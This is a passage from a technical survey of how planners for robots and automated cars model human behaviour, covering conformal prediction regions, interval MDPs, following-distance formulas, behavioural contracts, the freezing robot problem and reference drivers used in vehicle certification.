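|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction regions | 57.0% | 43.0% | – | 24.5% | 35.2% | – |
| One calibration | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 88.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% |
| Repeated calibration | 96.5% | 0.5% | 12.4% | 87.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 97.0% | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% |

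With two vehicles, the prediction regions were far too large, and one vehicle sometimes got stuck. With three vehicles, all of which used prediction regions and so changed their behaviour, the same calibration produced regions that failed to contain the vehicles' actual motion four times as often as they should have. Always widening the regions would not have corrected both problems.

Repeated calibration with retraining did best overall. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 9.6%" is relative; with three vehicles, success rose from 88.5% to 97.0%, or by 8.5 percentage points. Some of the other differences are too small to interpret. With two vehicles, for example, the two iterative versions differed by one successful run and two collisions in 200 test runs.

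Without retraining, repeated calibration was less reliable. With three vehicles, its success rate was slightly below that of a single calibration, and its regions missed a little more often than the target allowed. When Binny and Dixit kept recalibrating past their stopping point, the regions began to change again. They conclude that the point where the regions had settled is unstable in this case, which suggests that the convergence condition did not hold.

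Without the margin, collisions can return in the intermediate rounds. With two vehicles and no retraining, the collision rate fell from 42.5% at the start to zero after one update, then rose to 6.5% before falling to 2.5% and 0.5%. These collisions were simulated, but on a street every round would involve real people, so a designer would need a guarantee for each round, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues provide, or would have to run the early rounds somewhere else.

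### From simulated reactions to real people

The guarantee for each round depends on β, the limit on people's reactions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for β, but the result can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. For their simulated pedestrian, the formula gives a β of about 190 over 50 time steps if the car and pedestrian always stay at least 0.8 apart. Changing the car's velocity by 0.1 would then require a margin of about 19, roughly 24 times the radius the simulation settled on.

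They therefore suggest estimating β by trying several plans and taking the largest observed ratio of the change in behaviour to the change in plan. In a simulator, an engineer can run the same pedestrian, with the same random numbers, against two different plans. This is impossible with a real person, who can face only one plan at any given moment. Engineers can compare groups of people who faced different plans, but that does not directly show any individual's largest reaction.

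For some decisions, no finite β exists. A pedestrian who crosses only if the car is at least four seconds away will cross at 4.01 seconds and wait at 3.99, so a tiny change in the car's speed can move their path by several metres. The planner's best route can also change abruptly, from passing in front of a pedestrian to passing behind, when the tube grows by a centimetre, which makes L infinite as well. Searching directly for the radius avoids the assumption about L but still needs a finite β.

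A limit on how many people react might suit such decisions better than a limit on how strongly each person reacts. If a new plan changes the choices of at most 2% of pedestrians and leaves the other paths unchanged, the distribution shifts by at most 0.02 in total variation. With 99 walks and α = 0.05, the designer could then use the 97th smallest error instead of the 95th. This would work only if the share of people affected were smaller than the failure limit α, so the car would have to change its driving in small steps.

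The method also needs a safe starting radius. In the quadcopter study 8 metres was enough, and the other aircraft left room to fly around them. At a crossing, a pedestrian who is standing still could walk 7.5 metres in five seconds at 1.5 metres per second, and could run further. A car that keeps clear of that whole area will usually have to stop until the pedestrian has gone. Starting this way is possible only at a site where a car can stop for everyone during the first round.

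The number of repetitions is harder to accept. A 10% failure limit allows an average of 100 unsafe runs in each round of 1,000. Stricter limits need more data, because Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues lower α to

α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

before ranking the errors, where n is the number of runs and δ is the accepted chance that the recordings mislead. With δ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, this is positive only if n is more than about 15,000, and the designer has to collect that many runs again after every change of plan. Using the largest of 299 errors gives the same confidence with far fewer runs, though usually with a wider tube. The accepted chance of misleading recordings also applies to each round separately. If it really is 5% every time and the rounds are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 rounds has an invalid radius is 64%.

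These runs must also be repeatable, because the method repeatedly follows one plan from the same starting arrangement and compares everyone with the same predicted path. A shuttle that meets pedestrians at one crossing on a private site might come close to this, but a taxi that keeps meeting different street layouts does not.

Even at a single crossing, pedestrians may learn over a few weeks that the shuttle always stops, and begin to step out in front of it although its plan has not changed. The sensitivity bound covers reactions to the current plan, but not to what people learned about the shuttle in earlier rounds. A radius that seems to have settled may therefore become too small.

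All the experiments with reacting agents described here took place in simulation, and Binny and Dixit leave physical robots to future work. The simulated vehicles plan much like the vehicle under test, and the simulated pedestrian follows a single smooth formula. Neither can show how strongly real people react or how quickly they learn.

A trial with real participants could measure how a robot's plan affects people's behaviour before anyone relies on the full method. A slow robot on a closed course could use one of two plans, chosen at random for each person, so that the difference in people's paths shows the effect of the plan. Detecting small effects would take many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of people who wait, the experimenters would need about 3,800 crossings with each plan. Repeating the comparison with the same people several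 weeks later would show whether their behaviour had changed.

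## Planning against a range of human behaviour

Recalibrating after every change of plan takes thousands of recordings, and it never ends if people keep adapting. A designer can instead decide in advance how widely people's behaviour might vary and look for a plan that works across the whole range. The plan then works however people react to it, as long as their behaviour stays within the range. This range is called an ambiguity set, and it can come from data, physics or rules that people are supposed to follow.

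### Interval MDPs

An ordinary MDP gives every transition a single probability. An *interval MDP* gives it a lower and an upper limit, for example "between 1% and 6% of pedestrians step out here". Let V(s) be the probability of finishing the journey from state s without a collision, so that V is 1 at the destination and 0 after a collision. The best value that the planner can guarantee satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*,

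V(s) = max over a of [ min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · V(s′) ],

where 𝒫(s, a) contains every distribution over next states that respects the limits for action a. The planner picks the action, and an imagined opponent then picks the worst probabilities that the limits allow. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey, use the customary name "nature" for this opponent. A computer solves the equation in the same way as the one for an ordinary MDP. When later rewards count for less than earlier ones, there is exactly one solution to settle on, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) confirms.

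Finding the worst probabilities is easy. The program sets each outcome's probability to its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the outcome that is worst for the planner. Here is an invented example for a car that keeps its speed as it nears a crossing.

| Pedestrian's action | Allowed probability | Chance of a safe journey afterwards | Worst allowed case |
|---|---|---|---|
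| Steps out | 1–6% | 0.90 | 6% |
| Hesitates at the kerb | 3–15% | 0.99 | 14% |
| Waits | 80–95% | 0.999 | 80% |

The lower limits add up to 84%, which leaves 16 percentage points. The worst case assigns 5 of them to stepping out and the other 11 to hesitating, so the guaranteed chance of a safe journey is 0.9918. A planner that used single estimates of 2%, 8% and 90% would calculate 0.9963. If slowing down gives a 0.995 chance whatever the pedestrian does, the planner with single estimates keeps its speed and the robust planner slows down.

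The robust plan assumes less about people than the drone guarantee of Feng and colleagues. It requires only that the probabilities lie within their intervals. The probabilities may also change over time. Suilen and colleagues report that, when each state and action has separate limits, the guaranteed value is the same whether the probabilities stay fixed or change each time the same state and action recur. The guarantee also covers a pedestrian who responds to the car's plan, unless the response takes a probability outside its interval.

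### Why the limits must be independent

The equation handles each state and action separately, so the limits for one state and action must not depend on what happens in another. This condition is called *rectangularity*. People often violate it because the same habit shows up in many situations.

Suppose a delivery robot meets the same worker in a narrow corridor ten times a day. The worker always keeps to one side, but the designer doesn't know which. They pass smoothly if the robot takes the other side, but both have to stop if it takes the same side. The average number of smooth passes the robot can guarantee depends on what the opponent is allowed to do.

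| What the opponent may do | Guaranteed smooth passes out of ten |
|---|---|
| Choose the worker's side each time, after seeing the robot's choice | 0 |
| Choose the worker's side each time, before the robot chooses | 5 |
| Choose one side for the whole day | 9.5 |

Only the last row describes this worker. The robot guesses at the first meeting and has the answer for the other nine. The robust Bellman equation gives the result in the top row, because it lets the probabilities depend on the robot's action. Suilen and colleagues describe a small problem in which allowing this dependence is enough to lower the guaranteed reward from 75 to 55.

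A planner could drop the independence condition and reason about fixed habits directly, but this is much harder. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of lecture notes with the same title as the survey, uses a problem like the one in the corridor to show that the best plan may then have to depend on what happened earlier. Without independence, even working out how badly a given plan can do is NP-hard, which means that computing time grows explosively with problem size under every known method. With independence and simple limits such as intervals, it grows only polynomially. Designers therefore often keep the condition and plan against an opponent who is more capable than any real person.

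### Intervals from observations

The intervals have to come from somewhere. Suppose a designer watches n pedestrians, independent of one another, in the same situation, and a share p̂ of them step out. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far p̂ is likely to be from the true probability p:

Pr(|p̂ − p| > w) ≤ 2 exp(−2nw²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives w = √(ln 40/(2n)). With 50 observations, the designer can be 95% confident that p is within 0.19 of the observed share. Increasing the number of observations a hundredfold, to 5,000, shrinks this margin tenfold, to 0.019.

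Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds for rare actions because its interval has the same width for every value of p. If none of 5,000 pedestrians steps out, its upper bound on the probability is still 1.9%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated from the exact binomial distribution, lowers that bound to 0.074%. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) mentions it as a suitable choice for learning interval MDPs.

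They also describe how to get 95% confidence in a whole model. The designer divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among all the unknown probabilities. With 1,000 of them, each gets 0.005%, and Hoeffding's interval for 5,000 observations widens from ±0.019 to ±0.033. The widening is modest, but the designer needs 5,000 observations in each of the 1,000 cases, or 5 million in all.

In return, the designer can be 95% confident that the set contains the true model. If it does, the guarantees for all plans hold at once, so the planner can compare thousands of plans and choose the one with the best guaranteed value without invalidating the guarantee. With single estimates, the planner tends to choose a plan whose risk the model has underestimated, as the earlier example with twenty plans showed.

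However, more data cannot fix a model that leaves out a hidden state. The operators in the earlier example answer in time with probability 0.98 when attentive (80% of the time) and 0.60 when distracted. With 5,000 observations, the interval for the overall probability is about 0.885 to 0.923, which contains neither figure. If the machine repeats a missed prompt, the robust plan's upper limit on the chance of two misses is 0.115², or 1.3%. The actual chance is 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.40², or 3.2%, when operators stay in the same condition for both prompts. An interval from 0.60 to 0.98 would cover both conditions but raise the guaranteed limit to 16%.

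Intervals that include zero cause a different problem. Suppose the machine repeats a prompt every minute, and the probability of an answer each time is between 0 and 0.1. The operator never answers if the probability is 0, but will certainly answer eventually if it is even slightly higher. Requirements with "eventually" or "always" therefore depend on whether an action is possible at all, and Suilen and colleagues note that many methods assume the designer already knows this. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) extend the standard methods for checking such requirements to interval MDPs and find that what carries over depends sharply on the structure of the intervals. They also derive probabilistic guarantees for intervals learned from samples.

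### Shared causes and sampled people

Schnitzer and colleagues use some of the information that is lost under the independence condition. In their example, a Mars rover receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. How much each channel matters depends on the rover's position in a known way, but the channels' reliability is unknown. An interval learned at one position therefore limits the possible values at the others.

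The same idea applies to an operator. Suppose the probability of a timely answer is θ₁ in quiet periods and θ₂ in busy ones, and observations put θ₁ between 0.90 and 0.98 and θ₂ between 0.70 and 0.86. If a third kind of prompt arrives equally often in quiet and busy periods, the probability of a timely answer to it is (θ₁ + θ₂)/2. This must lie between 0.80 and 0.92 even if nobody has observed that kind of prompt, whereas an ordinary interval MDP would have to allow any value from 0 to 1.

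Shared causes break the independence condition, so finding an exact solution is again NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues replace the exact sets with slightly larger ones that are easier to handle, which keeps the guarantee valid. They report substantially tighter estimates than ordinary intervals give on a range of benchmarks. The benchmarks suit the method because the formulas that link the transitions are known. For people, these formulas are a parametric human model, and the guarantee fails if the model is misspecified. A designer gets some warning of this, because the formulas are probably wrong if no values of θ₁ and θ₂ fit all the observed intervals.

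Other methods treat the parameters as random, which suits a machine that will meet many different people. Suilen and colleagues give the example of estimating how likely it is that a drone can fly safely on a random day, using past weather as samples of possible days. Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, sample the parameters, check the resulting model for each sample, and calculate a limit on how often a new sample would fail the requirement. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of states or parameters, and several thousand gave tight limits in their experiments.

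If each sample is an operator, collecting several thousand samples would take a large study. Each sample must also be a complete set of parameters, but the designer would have only an estimate from a few hours of observation. According to Suilen and colleagues, Badings and colleagues also assumed that the planner observes the day's weather before it chooses a plan. The equivalent for people is a machine that has its operator's parameters before the mission begins. Finding one plan that works for most operators, without knowing which one is on duty, is a different and arguably harder problem.

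### Leaving some human choices open

A learned human model may predict behaviour well in some situations but not reliably in others. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2016) uses the model's probabilities where they are available and lets an opponent choose the human's behaviour elsewhere. A fuller version, *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans*, followed two years later.

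The modelled human walks along a pavement with three tasks: following a line of waypoints, avoiding obstacles and picking up litter. Earlier researchers had derived the behaviour from data on human walking. For each task, a table gives a score to a step left, straight ahead or right, based on the distance and angle of the nearest relevant object. For each possible step, the program adds up the three scores, weighted by how much the person cares about each task, and then turns the totals into probabilities with the noisy-rational formula.

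The tables use only the nearest object of each kind. On a grid, two obstacles are often equally near, and the model does not determine which one the person will react to. Junges and colleagues left this choice open, which made the human model an MDP with the unspecified choices as its actions. Adding a robot produced a two-player game, and a winning strategy for the robot is safe however the person resolves those choices.

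Junges and colleagues checked the human model by itself on a 20-by-20 grid before adding the robot, and found several faults. Most simulated walkers needed more than 30 steps to reach the far side, because the model rewarded them for touching waypoints but did not penalise walking in circles. They also had a substantial chance of leaving the grid, because the tables did not account for its edge. Some table entries were outliers. The chance of arriving varied considerably with how the open choices were resolved, so a planner that fixed them in one way without reporting it would have produced a misleadingly precise figure. Junges and colleagues also considered a memoryless model with a single setting for variability only a rough estimate of human behaviour.

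The check found these faults without any new data, which is a good argument for running one before planning with a human model.

The games were very large for such simple scenes. With two obstacles, two pieces of litter and three waypoints, an 8-by-8 grid produced 16 million states. In 2016, the program took 20 hours to build this game and three hours to solve it. For an 11-by-11 grid, building alone took 198 hours. By 2018, a more compact way of storing the states had cut building time to under 30 seconds, even for games with billions of states. But solving the 11-by-11 game still took 70 hours, and the compact version could not output the robot's strategy. Junges and colleagues obtained strategies only for the 8-by-8 grids and the smaller of two 11-by-11 games. They attributed part of the difficulty to the learned tables, which contain so many different probabilities that the usual methods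 for merging similar states barely helped.

A simplified version of the problem, with the open choices fixed by a rule, shows how speed trades off against safety. One strategy gave the robot a 92% chance of crossing the 8-by-8 grid without a crash within 10 steps and a 93% chance within 30. Another gave it chances of 90% and 99%. Accepting a slightly lower chance of a quick crossing therefore cut the chance of failing to cross safely within 30 steps from 7% to 1%.

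The guarantee covers ties between objects but not errors in the scores. Junges and colleagues also had no data on how people react to a moving robot. In one version the human ignored the robot, and in the other the human avoided it as if it were a fixed obstacle.

### A safe following distance

Designers can also rely on what people and vehicles can physically do, instead of on probabilities. The best-known example for cars is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its basic rule sets the distance an automated car must keep from the car in front.

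Suppose the front car, travelling at speed v_f, suddenly brakes as hard as it can, with deceleration B. It stops after v_f²/(2B). The automated car behind, travelling at speed v, takes a response time ρ to react. In the worst case it is accelerating at rate a during that time, so it covers vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes with a deceleration of at least b and covers another (v + aρ)²/(2b). The cars do not touch if the gap at the start is at least

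d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Let both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Then

d = 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres.

Changing one number at a time shows what the distance depends on.

| Assumption changed | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 62.6 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 54.3 m |
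| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 67.6 m |
| Automated car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 40.6 m |
| Automated car responds in half a second | 43.2 m |
| Front car stops instantly, for example by hitting a wall | 87.6 m |

Only the front car's braking depends on another person, and the manufacturer can measure everything else. If a designer assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 6 metres per second squared and its driver brakes at 8, the gap of 54.3 metres is 8.3 metres too short. In the worst case, the automated car hits the front car at about 8 metres per second, or 29 kilometres per hour.

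A car with good tyres on dry asphalt can brake somewhat harder than 8 m/s², and one that runs into a lorry stops almost at once. A designer who settles on 8 m/s² as the limit has judged harder stops improbable enough to ignore, although the formula contains no probability.

RSS adds rules for other situations, such as not cutting in recklessly and taking care where the view is blocked. The guarantee is that a car which follows the rules will never be to blame for a collision, though a driver following too closely can still hit it from behind. If every vehicle obeyed the rules, there would be no collisions.

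IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, calls for developers to make assumptions of this kind explicit. For common situations, such as following another car or passing a pedestrian, it lists the aspects of other road users' motion that a safety model must take into account, for example their hardest braking, highest speed or response time. It covers reasonably foreseeable behaviour, not everything physically possible. The standard does not set the values. One manufacturer could assume that the front car brakes at up to 6 m/s² and another could assume 8 m/s², and their cars' following distances would differ by 8.3 metres. The values also need to suit the country, because drivers and road surfaces vary.

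### Distances around industrial robots

Factories have used a similar calculation for much longer. ISO 13855, an international standard on where to place guards and sensors around machinery, assumes that people walk towards a machine at 1.6 metres per second and move their hands at 2 metres per second at close range. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people, uses the same walking speed when the robot does not measure how fast a person is moving. It also assumes that the person heads straight for the robot. The robot must stop before they meet, so the distance between them has to cover how far both move while the robot reacts and brakes, plus allowances for sensor errors and outstretched arms.

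Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then needs 0.3 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The arm travels 0.10 metres before it starts to brake and 0.15 metres while braking, so the separation must be at least 0.89 metres plus the allowances. If the person runs at 4 metres per second, this separation is nearly a metre too short.

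A single maximum speed for all people is easier to defend in a factory than in a street. Children do not usually enter factories, and people stay within the limit partly because employers can forbid running and retrain anyone who breaks the rule.

### Contracts between road users

Cheng and colleagues found that recordings cannot support very strict probability limits for drivers, and they proposed extending this kind of agreement to the road. A *behavioural contract* states what each party must do and what it may expect from the others. It is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning in which people have a duty to behave as assumed.

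With a one-second reaction time, the car in the earlier stopping-distance example needs 20 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. A contract for a pedestrian crossing could require the car to stop for anyone who enters the crossing while the car is at least 20 metres away, and require pedestrians not to step out when it is closer. If both comply, there is no collision, and the car doesn't need to predict who will step out. At 5 metres per second, the stopping distance is 7.5 metres, so pedestrians would only have to wait when the car is closer than that.

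Contracts can also prevent deadlock. In *Rules of the Road*, Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) designed a protocol in which each car announces its intended move and then checks whether the move is allowed. They proved that if every car follows the protocol, no cars collide and, in sparse traffic, every car eventually reaches its destination. That condition is plausible for machines running the same software but not for human drivers.

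One objection is that people break rules. Some are careless or in a hurry, a young child may not know the rule, and few adults can judge whether an approaching car is 20 metres away or 15. If one pedestrian in 10,000 breaks the rule, the planning guarantee still doesn't cover that pedestrian, although a court might now blame the pedestrian for a collision.

Violations can be put back into the calculation. Let ν be the probability that somebody breaks the contract in a ten-second interval. As with predicted regions, if emergency braking works in 99.9% of cases, ν can be as high as 1 in 100,000 without exceeding a collision limit of 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes about 300,000 intervals without a violation. The contract therefore still requires data about rare behaviour, but it makes the data easier to collect. A roadside camera can record how often people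 break a clear rule before any automated car arrives, whereas a predicted region has to be checked separately for each kind of situation. That rate may change once pedestrians discover that the new cars always stop for them.

### The freezing robot problem

A planner that guards against every possible human movement may leave the robot unable to move. Suppose a robot drives along a corridor 5 metres wide, and two people walk towards it side by side. Each is half a metre wide and may drift to either side of the predicted path at up to half a metre per second. A robust planner must keep the robot out of a band around each person that is 0.5 + t metres wide after t seconds. After two seconds, each band is 2.5 metres wide, and together they fill the corridor. The robot finds no safe route and stops, although the people would have made room for it.

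Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the Robot*. They argued that the more precise predictions other researchers had pursued don't address its main cause. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person would walk in its absence, a dense crowd might leave no gap wide enough for it to pass. People get through crowds because everyone gives way a little. Trautman and Krause built a model in which the paths of the robot and the people depend on one another, and paths that come too close together are improbable.

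The model was tested on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building. Its paths were about as good as those of the real pedestrians, and sometimes better. A planner that only made its predictions more certain was still highly overcautious. Recordings are a weak test of cooperation, though, because the people in them cannot respond to a simulated robot.

*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015) provided stronger evidence from 488 runs of a real robot through a crowded university cafeteria. At close to 0.8 people per square metre, the planner that anticipated cooperation did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not anticipate cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the one that did.

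Still, a planner that assumes people will make room again depends on a model of human behaviour. It is safe only while people notice the robot and can move, and an optimising planner will favour the routes on which it needs their help. This risk is acceptable for a small robot in a cafeteria, where a mistake usually means a bump, but not for a car.

Some researchers would keep the worst-case guarantee but weaken the condition it guarantees. *Personalizing Robot Assistance under Uncertainty about the Human* (Li, 2025), a doctoral thesis, considers a robot that helps people dress. The robot has to touch the person, and a rule against contact can make it stop when it is unsure how the person will move. Li's planner may either avoid a collision or make low-impact contact, which reduced the time for dressing tasks by 78%. Li reports no loss of safety, under a definition of safety that was changed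 to permit such contact. For mobile robots, designers sometimes guarantee only that the robot will be stationary if a collision happens, which is useful in a corridor but inadequate on a motorway.

Haimin Hu, who studied safe robot control at Princeton, discusses the same conflict in Robohub's *Interview with Haimin Hu* (2025). He asks whether it is enough for a car to avoid a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time, and how to judge a car that does so only by always stopping until the person has moved. He favours firm guarantees under a checked set of operating conditions, like those for bridges and lifts. The car would then learn about people as it drives, so that it loses less time to caution. For example, it might move slightly towards the next lane to find out whether a driver will let it in. The guarantee would hold even if the car learned something wrong, because the safe manoeuvre would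 stay available throughout.

Following distances raise a milder form of the problem. At 20 metres per second, RSS requires a gap of 62.6 metres, or more than three seconds, while the two-second rule taught to many drivers gives 40 metres. In heavy traffic other drivers will pull into the longer gap, and the automated car has to drop back each time. A manufacturer can shorten the required distance by fitting better brakes, without assuming anything more about people. Guaranteeing braking of at least 6 metres per second squared instead of 4 reduces the distance to 40.6 metres.

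### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they cost and in what they still take for granted about people.

| Method | Data needed | Computation | Caution | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval MDP | Often thousands of observations per unknown probability | Slightly more than an ordinary MDP | High if the intervals are wide | The state includes everything relevant, and the data are representative |
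| Intervals with shared parameters | Fewer, because situations inform one another | NP-hard exactly, easier with enlarged sets | Lower | The formulas linking the situations are right |
| Sampled parameters | Several thousand sets of parameters | One check per sample | Lower, because a small share of people may fail | New people resemble those sampled |
| Game with open choices | A fitted human model | Hours or days for small grids | High only where choices are open | The model is right everywhere else |
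| Physical limit | A few measured limits | One formula | High, especially in crowds | Nobody exceeds the limit |
| Behavioural contract | Counts of violations | Little, once the duties are fixed | Low | People know the rules and keep them |

A designer can combine several of these models, but it matters which model handles which decision. A car might use an interval MDP to choose its speed as it approaches a crossing, and a physical limit on pedestrian motion to decide the last moment at which it must brake. If the intervals are wrong, the car brakes hard or wastes time, but it does not hit anyone unless a pedestrian also exceeds the physical limit. With the roles reversed, the car would drive overcautiously throughout the approach and then rely on the intervals for the final braking decision, where an error does the most harm.

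## Human models in certification

Before a car built on these methods can carry the public, someone outside the company usually has to accept the assumptions about people used in its design. Human models have two roles in certification. One is as an assumption in a safety argument, as when Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds to a fault in the 737 MAX. The other is as a *reference driver*, a simulated person whom the certifier puts in the machine's place. The machine passes if it performs at least as well as the reference driver.

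An error in modelled reaction time has opposite effects depending on whether the model represents the person who takes over from the car or the reference driver the car is judged against. Suppose real drivers need 1.5 seconds to respond and the model's driver needs 2.5. A car that relies on a person to take over will ask for help a second earlier than it needs to, which is cautious. If the model is the reference driver, the error makes the test too lenient. At 20 metres per second, the modelled driver travels 20 metres further than a real one before braking, so a car can pass despite hitting something that most people would have avoided. A regulator who wants to err on the side of safety therefore needs to assume slow reactions for the person taking over and fast reactions for the reference driver.

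### The model drivers in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 (2021) covers automated lane keeping systems, which do all the driving for part of a motorway journey. Such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Where the regulation gives no specific rule, the 2021 text reproduced by Lexploria requires the system to keep risks at least as low as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

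To make that phrase testable, an annex describes two model drivers and three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, by researchers at the European Commission, explains that a collision counts as preventable if the model driver avoids it, and the automated car must then avoid it too. If the model driver crashes, the automated car only has to make the crash less severe.

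One of the models, from Japan, consists of a fixed reaction time followed by a fixed response. For a cut-in, its inputs are the positions and speeds of the two cars. The reaction time starts when the other car has moved 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

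Suppose the automated car is 5 metres per second faster than the car cutting in. The gap shrinks by 5.75 metres during the 1.15 seconds before the model driver brakes, by another 2.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by 0.5 metres under full braking, a total of about 8.8 metres. The automated car is therefore required to avoid a collision if the gap is 9 metres at the start of those 1.15 seconds, but not if it is 8 metres. Each tenth of a second added to the model's delay raises this threshold by half a metre.

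European Commission researchers developed the other model, in which the driver grades the risk continuously instead of noticing a danger at a single moment. The driver brakes gently when the gap begins to look unsafe and hard when a collision threatens.

The two models were in the regulation before anyone had checked them against human behaviour in real emergencies. Researchers later simulated 38 near-crashes from American recordings, all of them cut-ins, with each model in place of the human driver. One model generally braked later than the people had, and turned some of the near-crashes into crashes. The other generally braked much earlier, perhaps because it reacted too readily to small sideways movements. Every human driver in the sample had avoided a collision, so the sample favours people who did well. Even so, a model that crashes where ordinary people did not is a poor example of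 a competent and careful driver. A manufacturer may take guidance from either model, and whether a collision counts against its car can depend on which one it uses.

The descriptions of the situations are simplified too. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares how the driver models perform in recorded traffic and in the same events reduced to the few numbers the regulation uses. A recorded driver may start to change lane, hesitate and then continue, but a description with one constant sideways speed leaves out the hesitation, so the result for the reference driver applies to a slightly different event from the one that happened.

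The numbers depended on more than physiology. Documents listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* show that trade associations for car makers and suppliers submitted concerns about the proposed performance model in July 2021, along with a paper on feasible braking. The industry has an interest in a lenient model, but it also has expertise in braking.

### The UN rules of 2026

Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems in general on 24 June 2026. The rules come in two versions, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a parallel UN Regulation, because countries belong to different treaties.

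Neither version had much legal force in late 2026. The treaty's members have six months from official notice to object to the UN Regulation, which takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do, so it could not apply before the last week of December. The Global Technical Regulation binds manufacturers only once a country has written it into its own law. Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its vehicle standards in the coming years.

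The new rules have no equivalent of the line at 8.8 metres. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft prescribes no single measure of performance. Manufacturers must instead write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they must also run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor and report on their vehicles after deployment.

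The new UN rules on automated driving systems give manufacturers more say over human models. Under Regulation No. 157, the regulator supplies the reference driver, which has known faults. A manufacturer can now propose its own, but an assessor must decide whether it is better or only easier to beat. The FIA, a federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the beginning of a framework, but warned against treating them as "definitive validation" of the technology.

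### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo already has its own reference driver, NIEON, which it built to assess whether a person would have avoided a particular collision. Fleet mileage only shows how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers overall. NIEON models a driver who is unimpaired and whose eyes are on the conflict. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because real drivers are sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

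The model's response time comes from the surprise-based rule of Engström, Liu and colleagues, fitted to people who were watching the road when a conflict began. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the fit as a straight line:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time.

The ramp-up time is the time from the first sign that something is wrong until the conflict is plain. If, for illustration, a driver's response time is 0.5 seconds plus 0.8 times the ramp-up time, the driver responds in 0.66 seconds when the ramp-up takes 0.2 seconds, and in 2.1 seconds when it takes 2 seconds.

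The intercept sets how strict the test is, and Waymo chooses its value for its own acceptance test. Lowering the intercept has much the same effect as choosing a faster percentile of the human population. The data do not determine which percentile a "careful" driver belongs to.

Waymo tested the model on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. According to The Robot Report, the modelled driver would have prevented 62% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software would have prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The modelled driver's results are good evidence that the standard is demanding, since none of the real drivers prevented the crash. But somebody has usually driven badly in a fatal crash, so an attentive driver would compare well. Waymo also produced the results for both the model and its own software, so the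 comparison is not independent.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a successor, ReD, short for Reference Driver. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it. The simulated driver perceives other vehicles through looming, the growth of their visual image as they get closer, and expects them to obey the rules of the road. It accumulates "surprise" when events go against its preferences, and makes a new plan once enough has built up. In one run, the car ahead braked hard while travelling at 15 metres per second. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

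Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters by hand until it reproduced human behaviour in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing the centre line. They then tested it, without further changes, on a third situation whose data they had not used, in which a car turns right into the driver's path. The model's median response times were within about 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. But all three situations involve only one other vehicle, which does not react to the driver, and none involves a pedestrian.

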